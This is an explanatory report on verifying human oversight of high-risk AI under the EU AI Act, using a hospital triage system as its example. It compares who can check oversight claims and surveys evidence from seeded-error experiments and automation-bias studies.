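# Who can verify human oversight of AI: government regulators, notified bodies or private auditors

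## What is claimed when human oversight is called effective, and who can check it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies behind "high-risk" systems to make sure that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that score credit, decide on welfare benefits or sort emergency calls. Each company will have to claim that its product meets this requirement. A government agency, a private certifier designated by a state, or an independent auditor with no official role might check that claim.

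Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks the patients in its emergency department by urgency. The maker concedes that the ranking will sometimes be wrong, but says the triage nurses can catch and correct its mistakes. Under the Act, the maker is the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The nurses are the overseers.

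Such a system is high-risk. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that prioritises emergency patients without making a clinical assessment. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes draft guidelines under which triage software may also count as a medical device, in which case device law determines who checks it. The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices.

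### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The central requirement is in Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from both proper use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A plausible example of such misuse is a hospital ranking children with a system meant for adults.

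The article does not define "effectively", but its paragraphs together support defining effective human oversight as the ability of assigned people to notice when an AI system is going wrong and to disregard, override or stop it in time. "In time" is inferred from the purpose of preventing harm, since a nurse who spots the error after the patient has collapsed is too late to prevent it.

Paragraph 3 lets the provider meet the duty in either or both of two ways. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a warning when the ranking rests on missing data. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a nurse rechecks everyone in the lower half of the queue every half hour. Both kinds of measure must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can therefore meet part of its Article 14 duty with a written instruction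 that only the hospital can carry out.

Under paragraph 4 the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions. A nurse might need to know that the ranking is weak for patients who cannot describe their symptoms.
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
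- (c) interpret the output correctly. Fourth place in the queue could mean "can wait an hour" or merely "less urgent than three others".
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

All five points concern what the overseers are able to do. Even point (b) requires only that nurses can stay aware of automation bias, not that they are free of it.

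Paragraph 5 is different because it requires people to act. It covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A verifier can check a log for two confirmations, but could not tell from it whether they were careful or hurried.

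Whether the nurses can catch mistakes also depends on the hospital. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

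According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a reprint of the amended law, a public hospital, or a private one that provides a public service, must also complete an assessment before first using a system on the Act's own list. The assessment must describe how the hospital will implement the oversight measures, and the hospital must send the results to the authority that polices the market. The authority receives a description of the measures but no test of whether they work.

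It is still unclear how much competence is "necessary". The 2026 amendment softened a related duty on AI literacy, so that providers and deployers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, while Article 26 kept its stricter wording. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance was to follow.

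### Being present, being able to intervene, and intervening

The maker's statement about the nurses can mean three things. The first is that a nurse is present somewhere between the ranking and the patient. The second is that a nurse is able to intervene, with the information, skill, time, authority and controls to change the order. The third is that a nurse does intervene when it matters, so that if the system puts a patient with sepsis in ninth place, a nurse notices and moves that patient up.

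Presence is the easiest of these to document, and people often document nothing else. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have in a decision process. A "gate" is someone whose contribution the process needs before it can produce a decision, and a "switch" is someone who can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise go through. If an AI-ranked queue takes effect only after a nurse signs it off, the nurse is a gate; if it takes effect unless a nurse objects, the nurse is a switch. A gate may be worthless as a safeguard, because a nurse who clicks "approve" on every ranking without judging any of them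 is not overseeing the system. On their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They concede that nobody has a ground truth for what is "safe enough".

Article 14 is mostly about enabling people to intervene, but patients need them to actually do so. Nurses who can't intervene whenever the ward is busy hardly have the ability, and the best evidence that they can catch errors is that they do. But counting interventions doesn't provide that evidence. As Baum and Laux point out, a person who watches and rightly leaves a correct output alone is still doing the job. A month without overrides could mean that the ranking was excellent or that nobody was checking it. The important question is whether a nurse would have stepped in had the ranking been wrong, and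 testing that takes purpose-built methods, such as planting known errors.

Adding a person may not improve the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but improved it on creative tasks and where the AI was not better. If that pattern holds in triage, a more accurate ranking could leave nurses with less to add, and the assurance that "our system is very good and nurses check it" would be weaker than it sounds.

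Demonstrating a stop button proves only part of the ability to intervene. It shows that a command reaches the machine and that the machine halts, which covers only point (e) of paragraph 4. It does not show whether a nurse would notice a wrong ranking, know why to distrust it, and have the authority and time to overrule it. A stop button is also the wrong tool for most errors in a triage queue. If one patient is in the wrong place, staff need to change one line, but halting the system leaves them to sort the whole waiting room by hand. Baum and Laux give the harder case of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, where the driver has a full set of controls but the event is too fast for anyone to use them.

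The nurses face a further difficulty because they both use the ranking and check it. Baum and Laux call this role duality, and warn that it brings conflicts of interest and automation bias. In one of their examples, which is close to the hospital's, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and over long use the system's predictions reshape the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician may then have full formal power to override the system but no independent view on which to base that decision. Baum and Laux propose having someone away from the front line review patterns across many cases, and designing the system to show where a user's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

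### Why the hospital and the patient cannot easily check

The hospital is a professional buyer and can observe the ward directly, but it has limited evidence and a stake in the result. It has the instructions for use and perhaps a demonstration, but no general right to the provider's training data or test files. It learns slowly from its own experience, because dangerous misrankings may be rare and a patient who waited too long but recovered leaves no record of an error. The hospital also chose the product and supplies the overseers, so a finding that the nurses miss mistakes would reflect badly on its own staffing.

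The patient is in a worse position to check. Under Article 26, the hospital must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but the notice does not have to include how often nurses correct the system. Someone with chest pain is also unlikely to compare hospitals' correction rates before choosing one.

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that puts a system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides. They say suppliers rarely explain how the human input will be meaningful. They add that some rights to an explanation under EU data protection law apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal human can leave the affected person with less information than full automation would.

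### Who could check instead

Without an outside verifier, the law relies on the provider's own assessment. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it, and internal control is the version the provider carries out itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verify that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. Nobody appoints a checker, the provider pays for the assessment, and only the provider can act on a bad result. Internal control is the baseline for judging any outside verifier, although an authority can later require the provider to demonstrate conformity.

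A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The state's notifying authority may put forward only bodies that meet the Act's conditions (*Article 30 Notification Procedure*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Accreditation, a national accreditation body's formal finding that an assessor is competent, can support the designation but does not replace it. The conditions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, require the body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, to do no consultancy work that conflicts with that independence, and to have qualified staff permanently available. Its staff are also bound to professional secrecy, so the hospital cannot get the file just by asking.

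The provider ordinarily picks the notified body and pays it. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes what the body may then inspect:

- the technical documentation and, where relevant, the data used to train and test the system;
- further evidence or tests from the provider, or tests of its own if the provider's do not satisfy it;
- the trained model itself, but only once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient;
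- the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems.

The annex does not provide for a visit to the hospital. If the notified body is dissatisfied, it can refuse a certificate or attach conditions to one. After certification, it audits the provider periodically. It cannot fine anyone or order a ward to switch the system off.

Agency review is examination by a government body's own staff. In each member state, market surveillance authorities investigate products already on sale. At the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and, since 2026, some AI systems. Both have a legal mandate and public funding, although the European Union's amending regulation lets the AI Office reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules. That regulation also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority. Its officials can demand information,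 enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. They can also require corrective measures, impose fines and take a system off the market. Most deployers, including the hospital, stay under the national authority, and Article 26 obliges them to cooperate with it. Of the possible verifiers, the national authority therefore has the clearest legal access to both the provider's file and the nurses.

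A third-party auditor is an outside assessor that is not the company, its customer or a government agency, and is not acting as a notified body. Whoever wants the audit appoints the auditor and normally pays for it. The contract determines the auditor's access. A provider can give access to the model but not to the hospital's ward, and a hospital can do the reverse. The auditor can withhold its approval or, if the contract permits, publish its findings, but it cannot issue orders. When the AI Office appoints outside auditors to assist it, however, the Office can act on their findings.

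### Five tests of a verifier

A verifier's finding on the triage system is credible only to the extent that the verifier passes five tests. Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another, because an inspector who has full legal powers but no time to visit will find nothing.

1. *Independence.* The verifier should lose nothing by reporting that the nurses miss errors. A ban on consultancy helps, but a fee from the provider, and the hope of the next one, can remain.
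2. *Competence.* It has to understand the software and also the people: workload, automation bias, and what a triage nurse can judge in the time available.
3. *Access to the system in use.* The provider's documents describe intended oversight. Whether it happens depends on the ward, including the night shift with two nurses absent.
4. *Capacity.* It needs enough qualified staff for all the systems that fall to it, and enough to return when the provider changes the software or the hospital changes its rota.
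5. *Power to act on a bad finding.* Someone must be able to make the provider redesign the interface, make the hospital suspend the system, or take the product off the market. If the verifier cannot do this itself, its finding has to reach a body that can and will.

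## What evidence would show that human oversight works?

A verifier can check the claim about the triage nurses by using a checklist to inspect training records, written procedures and on-screen controls, or by showing the nurses bad rankings and counting how many they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places these methods at opposite ends of a range. Checklists are quick and resemble the audits companies already know, but a hospital could pass one while its nurses miss most errors. An empirical test measures how well the nurses catch errors, but it costs more, requires people trained in running studies with human participants, and may reveal little about a different ward.

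### What an assessor can tick off

Langer and colleagues give three sample checklist items, each a near-direct translation of a point in Article 14:

- *The overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI output too much.* A signature on a training sheet settles this. It leaves open whether the nurse behaves any differently when a confident ranking appears on the screen.
- *The overseer has had enough training to understand the system's capacities and limits.* An assessor can confirm the hours and the syllabus. A nurse may still recite a limit correctly in the classroom and fail to recognise it in a patient at four in the morning.
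- *A stop button lets the overseer intervene.* Pressing it proves only that the machine halts.

A longer list helps only partly. Langer and colleagues note that it could grow without limit, with items ranging from the skills an overseer needs to the longest an overseer should work at a stretch. They add that it is unclear how often an assessor should repeat the assessment, and warn that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

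A more elaborate scheme can have the same gap. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, broke the Act's requirements down into concrete checks. They labelled each one a "control", meaning a look at procedures, documents and safeguards, or a "test", meaning an empirical evaluation of how something behaves under set conditions. For human oversight they list seven checks:

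- an operator can take control at any time;
- operators are able to supervise the system and intervene;
- the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements;
- users receive clear information and can give or withhold consent;
- users can adapt the system to their preferences;
- users can switch AI functions on or off;
- tamper-evident logs record the system's actions.

All seven human oversight checks are labelled "control", and three of them concern users' choices rather than overseers' work. Under technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests, including stress testing and fault injection. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that the mapping is exhaustive, and an assessor could use an experiment to answer the item on supervision. But an assessor who followed the labels would stress-test the software and only review the arrangements for the nurses.

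Specific questions about oversight produce better evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions for hiring software, such as how the company logs overrides and whether recruiters can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases. To answer these, a company has to describe what it actually does. If recruiters can override only in listed exceptions, they lack the power to do so "in any particular situation", which point (d) of Article 14 requires. The answers still only describe measures and don't show how many errors recruiters caught.

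Checklists are good at finding certain failures, such as software that has no override function or keeps no log. In those cases the verifier doesn't need to run an experiment. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That sequence would miss a hospital with complete paperwork but inattentive nurses, because the checklist would give a clear result and nothing would trigger the test.

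### Counting hits and false alarms

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm takes a long time to show up in statistics, especially where the worst errors are rare, so it is easier to measure how well overseers detect errors. Tests can do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study radiologists and baggage screeners.

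Each ranking is either faulty or sound, and the nurse either overrides it or leaves it alone. Overriding a faulty ranking is a hit, and leaving it alone is a miss. Overriding a sound ranking is a false alarm. A verifier needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a nurse who overrode everything would catch every fault and be useless. The measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines them:

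d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the nurse overrides sound rankings as often as faulty ones and cannot tell them apart. A nurse who caught 99% of faulty rankings and overrode 1% of sound ones would score about 4.7. Definitions vary between studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same formula to people deciding whether to take AI advice, but counts accepting correct advice as a hit.

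In a seeded-error test, the tester hides known faults among an AI system's outputs and measures how many the overseers catch. Suppose the tester takes 300 past cases and plants a fault in 30 of the rankings, for instance by putting a patient with signs of sepsis near the bottom of the queue. The nurses review all 300 without knowing which are faulty. They catch 18 of the 30 faults, a hit rate of 60%, and wrongly override 27 of the 270 sound rankings, a false-alarm rate of 10%. That gives d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, which means the nurses can tell faulty rankings from sound ones, but not reliably.

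Accuracy alone would not have shown this. The nurses handled 261 of the 300 cases correctly, or 87%, while a nurse who never changed a ranking would have scored 90%.

Thirty faults is also a small sample. The 95% interval around the 60% hit rate runs from about 42% to 75%, so the nurses could plausibly be missing most faults or catching three in four. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way would take about 90 planted faults, assuming each fault is an independent trial. It would take more if two nurses reviewed most of them or if the faults were all similar. Waiting for natural faults would take even longer. If 1% of rankings are faulty, finding 30 faults would take about 3,000 cases, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each case.

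The same rates look different in ordinary use, where faults are rarer than in the test:

| | Seeded test: 300 cases, 10% faulty | Ordinary use: 10,000 decisions, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 18 of 30 | 60 of 100 |
| Faults that pass | 12 | 40 |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | 27 of 270 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 40% | under 6% |

Over 10,000 decisions, the nurses stop 60 faults, let 40 through and override 990 sound rankings. Compared with no checking, this does more good than harm only if the average fault is more than 16.5 times as bad as the average wrong override (990 divided by 60). That seems plausible when the fault is ranking a patient with sepsis ninth, provided a wrong override only moves someone up a few places and delays the others slightly. It may not be plausible for a loan application. Article 14 sets no pass mark, so a verifier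 that reports that 60% of faults were stopped must still argue whether that is effective for this use.

### Why people may catch fewer faults when faults are rare

The right-hand column assumes that nurses who catch 60% of faults when one ranking in ten is faulty will also catch 60% when one in a hundred is, but they may well catch fewer. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets in material such as letter arrays, baggage scans and medical images. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations between medium and low prevalence, a very large effect, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed. In individual studies, making targets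 rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30%, 40% or more.

The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate), or about 0.5 for the nurses in the seeded test. Suppose that on the ward they can still tell faulty rankings from sound ones equally well, so d′ stays at 1.5, but the rarity of faults makes them more reluctant to override, raising c to 1. Their hit rate then drops to about 41% and their false-alarm rate to about 4%. Over 10,000 decisions, they miss 59 faults instead of 40 and override about 380 sound rankings instead of 990.

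The shift may be smaller in triage. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which ward nurses seldom do. And reading a triage ranking is not a visual search. But related tasks show similar patterns. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data for AI systems missed more of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. In an experiment described in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock AI model drew boxes around suspected targets. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around something that was not a target. If that carries over to triage, nurses could catch a smaller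 share of the remaining faults as the ranking improves.

Planting faults can change the detection rate that the tester wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the students believing that Ts had become more common. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the extra displays had shown more often. Nurses who know that a test is under way may therefore do better than on an ordinary shift, especially at catching the type of fault that the tester planted.

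### What happened when researchers planted errors

Warnings, training and self-confidence are the easiest things to record on a checklist, but recent experiments suggest that none of them can replace measuring the share of AI errors that human overseers catch.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for either a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group decided alone, a second had recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a "generic" system that used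 both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without either system favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not, and the generic system led its users to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. Everyone in that group received the warning, so the experiment shows that the warning was not enough to prevent discrimination, but not whether it had any effect.

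These professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. An assessor reading a log of their decisions might have taken this for independent judgment. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared whole groups. The stakes were low, as recruiters earned an average of about €6 and bankers about €4.40, and the "applicants" had only done sums or played a trust game. Still, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes.

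Training did little better in medicine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions shown to one group, while the other group saw error-free suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the tool, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, but the result does not depend on how often that model erred unaided, because the researchers inserted the errors.

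In an earlier study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice, since the AI was simulated. They do show that experience reduces the problem without removing it, so a verifier that tests only senior staff will overestimate how well staff as a whole catch the AI's errors.

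The most detailed evidence of how checking fails comes from a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to do six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

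Visible errors made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had openly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no difference when they simply compared silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, a test that alternates obvious and subtle faults will overstate how alert people are on an uneventful day.

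Success also depended heavily on the defect. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so whoever chooses which defects to plant strongly influences the result. A provider that writes its own test could get a high score without falsifying anything, by planting defects that are easy to see. Skill also mattered, with self-described beginners resolving 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

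Activity logs were a weak guide to whether people had resolved a defect. Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish those who resolved it from those who missed it, though those who resolved it spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Time on the task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when people resolved the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. A verifier could treat very short review times as a warning sign, but a long one might only mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

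### What the draft European standard covers

Whether companies run such tests will depend partly on prEN 18229-3, a technical standard on human oversight that European standards bodies are drafting. If the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard, and products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In August 2026 DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft in English as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

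The draft's table of contents covers much more than the stop button. The part on risk management has headings for risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has headings on conditions, documentation and limits on residual risk for measures that a provider leaves to the deployer. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state. Remote biometric identification has its own clause, which includes the independence and competence of the reviewers.

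For a verifier, the most important heading is "Testing for automation bias". It separates testing from awareness, which has its own heading just before, so it goes further than the first sample checklist item. The testing clause takes up less than a page, and the headings do not show whether it calls for real overseers, a minimum number of planted faults or a pass mark. If the clause is loosely worded, a provider could make the test as easy as it liked and still comply.

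Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a seeded-error test in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to analyse how people respond. In one example, an AI system for insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. The guide confines the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. Airports accept that risk in a controlled form. Becker and colleagues describe security software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies the screener at once when a detected threat was artificial. Hospitals could copy this only if the software withdrew the false ranking before anyone acted on it.

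### Can anyone verify oversight at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. If he is right, a certificate of effective oversight would be false. A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is consistent with his argument. Participants judged pretrial defendants with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) notes the irony that companies often build AI systems to outperform human experts and then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

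The experiments above support much of Green's pessimism about human overseers, but not pessimism about verification, because each experiment measured how well people did. If nurses cannot catch a triage system's errors, a sound seeded-error test will show a low hit rate, and the verifier can refuse to confirm the claim. Langer and colleagues cite Green's article when they describe empirical testing as a way to demonstrate compliance.

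People do catch AI errors in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, but also an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Performance varies enough with the task, the person and the feedback to be a reason to test each system in its setting. Green's conclusion may be right for only some systems.

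A different objection, in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), is that outsiders can see that a company assigned and trained someone to oversee an AI system, but not whether that person could really overturn a wrong result. Bauer's formal model is based on the view that the system's output doesn't reveal this ability. A regulator can verify it "no better than a client can", Bauer writes, so the provider must vouch for it by promising to pay if the service fails.

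Suppose a failure costs the client v, and the client can prove the failure with probability θ. To make the client whole on average, the provider must promise to pay at least v/θ. If proof succeeds half the time, that is twice the loss. The provider also needs enough capital to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. Bauer argues that courts will do so only if they recognise preserved oversight ability as an interest worth protecting, while clients will pay for that ability only if courts enforce the promise. The market can settle into a state where courts enforce these larger payments or one where they limit payment to the loss. A computer proof checker has confirmed the core of this mathematics.

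The sentence about regulators is a premise of the model, so the proof does not establish it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, supports the premise by pointing out that outsiders can observe only procedure. But he also cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. The researchers observed what the premise treats as hidden, and a regulator with access to the overseers could do the same.

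A hospital could test its own nurses by planting errors in the AI's output and checking whether they catch them, and the method would work as well as it does for a regulator. The regulator's advantage, if it has one, is that it can demand access and has less to lose from a bad result. Bauer also argues persuasively that people gradually lose the ability to override a system when it performs well, which fits the findings on rare faults. Test results from January may therefore be a poor guide to how well the nurses oversee the system in December.

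Planted faults can test oversight only where people agree on what counts as a fault, and Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Gaudeul and colleagues could detect discrimination only in the pattern of many choices, since hiring one man over one woman need not be an error. Testers also plant only the faults they have thought of, so they may miss the one that harms a patient.

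### What any verifier needs

The test should use the people who will do the job. A provider can easily recruit its own engineers or a hospital's most enthusiastic nurses, but the findings for radiologists and programmers show how much results depend on who takes part. For the triage system, the tester should draw nurses from the rota, including recent recruits and agency staff, and report the spread of their scores as well as the average. Scoring nurses individually requires showing each of them many more faults than scoring the group does. A nurse who catches three faults out of five has a hit rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

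Those nurses also need a realistic workload during the test. In a quiet room with 300 records and no patients, they can spend a minute on each ranking that they would not have on a Saturday night. The tester should reproduce the usual time per case, interruptions and shift length. The planted faults should vary in type and be as rare as the sample size allows, and someone independent of the provider should select them.

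Field data can show whether the test result also holds on the ward. Override logs are not enough on their own, because they contain hits and false alarms but no misses. To find the misses, a clinician who has not seen the AI's rankings has to reassess a random sample of cases where nurses left the ranking unchanged. The sample must be large because, if 1% of rankings are faulty and nurses catch 60% of the faults, 1,000 unchanged rankings would contain only four or five faults. To detect discrimination, the verifier needs totals by group over months, because reviewing cases one at a time would not reveal it.

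Finally, the verifier has to repeat the test when conditions change. AESIA's guide advises special attention whenever the provider introduces new data or a new version of the model. An update may remove the faults that nurses had learned to spot and introduce others. A redesigned screen or a night shift with fewer staff can also change the share of faults that nurses catch, even if the software stays the same. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, but they name updates and changes of personnel as possible occasions. The provider knows about the updates and the hospital knows about the personnel, so the verifier needs to deal with both to know when to test again.

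## Which body checks which AI system under the EU AI Act?

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider checks its own claim about human oversight, and no outside check is required before the system goes on sale. The exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in certain products, such as medical devices, whose own safety law requires an outside verifier. After the sale, public authorities can investigate any high-risk system, and they are the only verifiers with a legal right to enter the deployer's premises.

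Article 43 determines who checks what before sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* page has the rules for listed uses, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced the paragraph on products in July 2026. With supervision after sale added, the routes are:

| System | Who checks it | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit, education and emergency triage | The provider (internal control) | The provider | Before sale |
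| Biometric systems, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | The provider | Before sale; periodic audits too if a notified body is involved |
| Biometric systems, standards missing or not fully applied | A notified body that the provider chooses | The provider | Before sale, then periodic audits |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, if they go through the notified-body procedure | A market surveillance authority acting as the notified body | Not specified in Article 43 | Before use, then periodic audits |
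| AI in products whose own law requires an outside assessment | A notified body for that kind of product | The manufacturer | Before sale, then periodic audits |
| AI in products whose own law lets the maker rely on standards | The manufacturer, if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements | The manufacturer | Before sale |
| The few systems that both fall to the AI Office and need an outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | The provider, directly to the notified body | Before sale |
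| All high-risk systems | A national market surveillance authority or the AI Office | The public, though the authority may be able to reclaim its costs if it finds a breach | At any time after sale |

A provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters what the system is for. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set in advance and described in its documentation do not count. A triage system of this kind could change its rankings within those limits without a new assessment, even if the nurses no longer recognised its typical faults.

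### Listed uses outside biometrics

Annex III of the Act groups the listed uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring and emergency triage), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers must use internal control for all of these except biometrics.

The maker of a CV-screening tool cannot choose a stricter route under the Act by getting an official certificate from a notified body, even if its customers would like one. It can hire a third-party auditor and put the report in its file, but the report does not replace any step of the legal procedure. The same applies to the maker of a tool that helps police officers weigh evidence.

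The provider's review under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* could reveal a missing override function. Unless the provider chose to test recruiters and recorded the results, the review would not reveal that they accept whatever the tool recommends.

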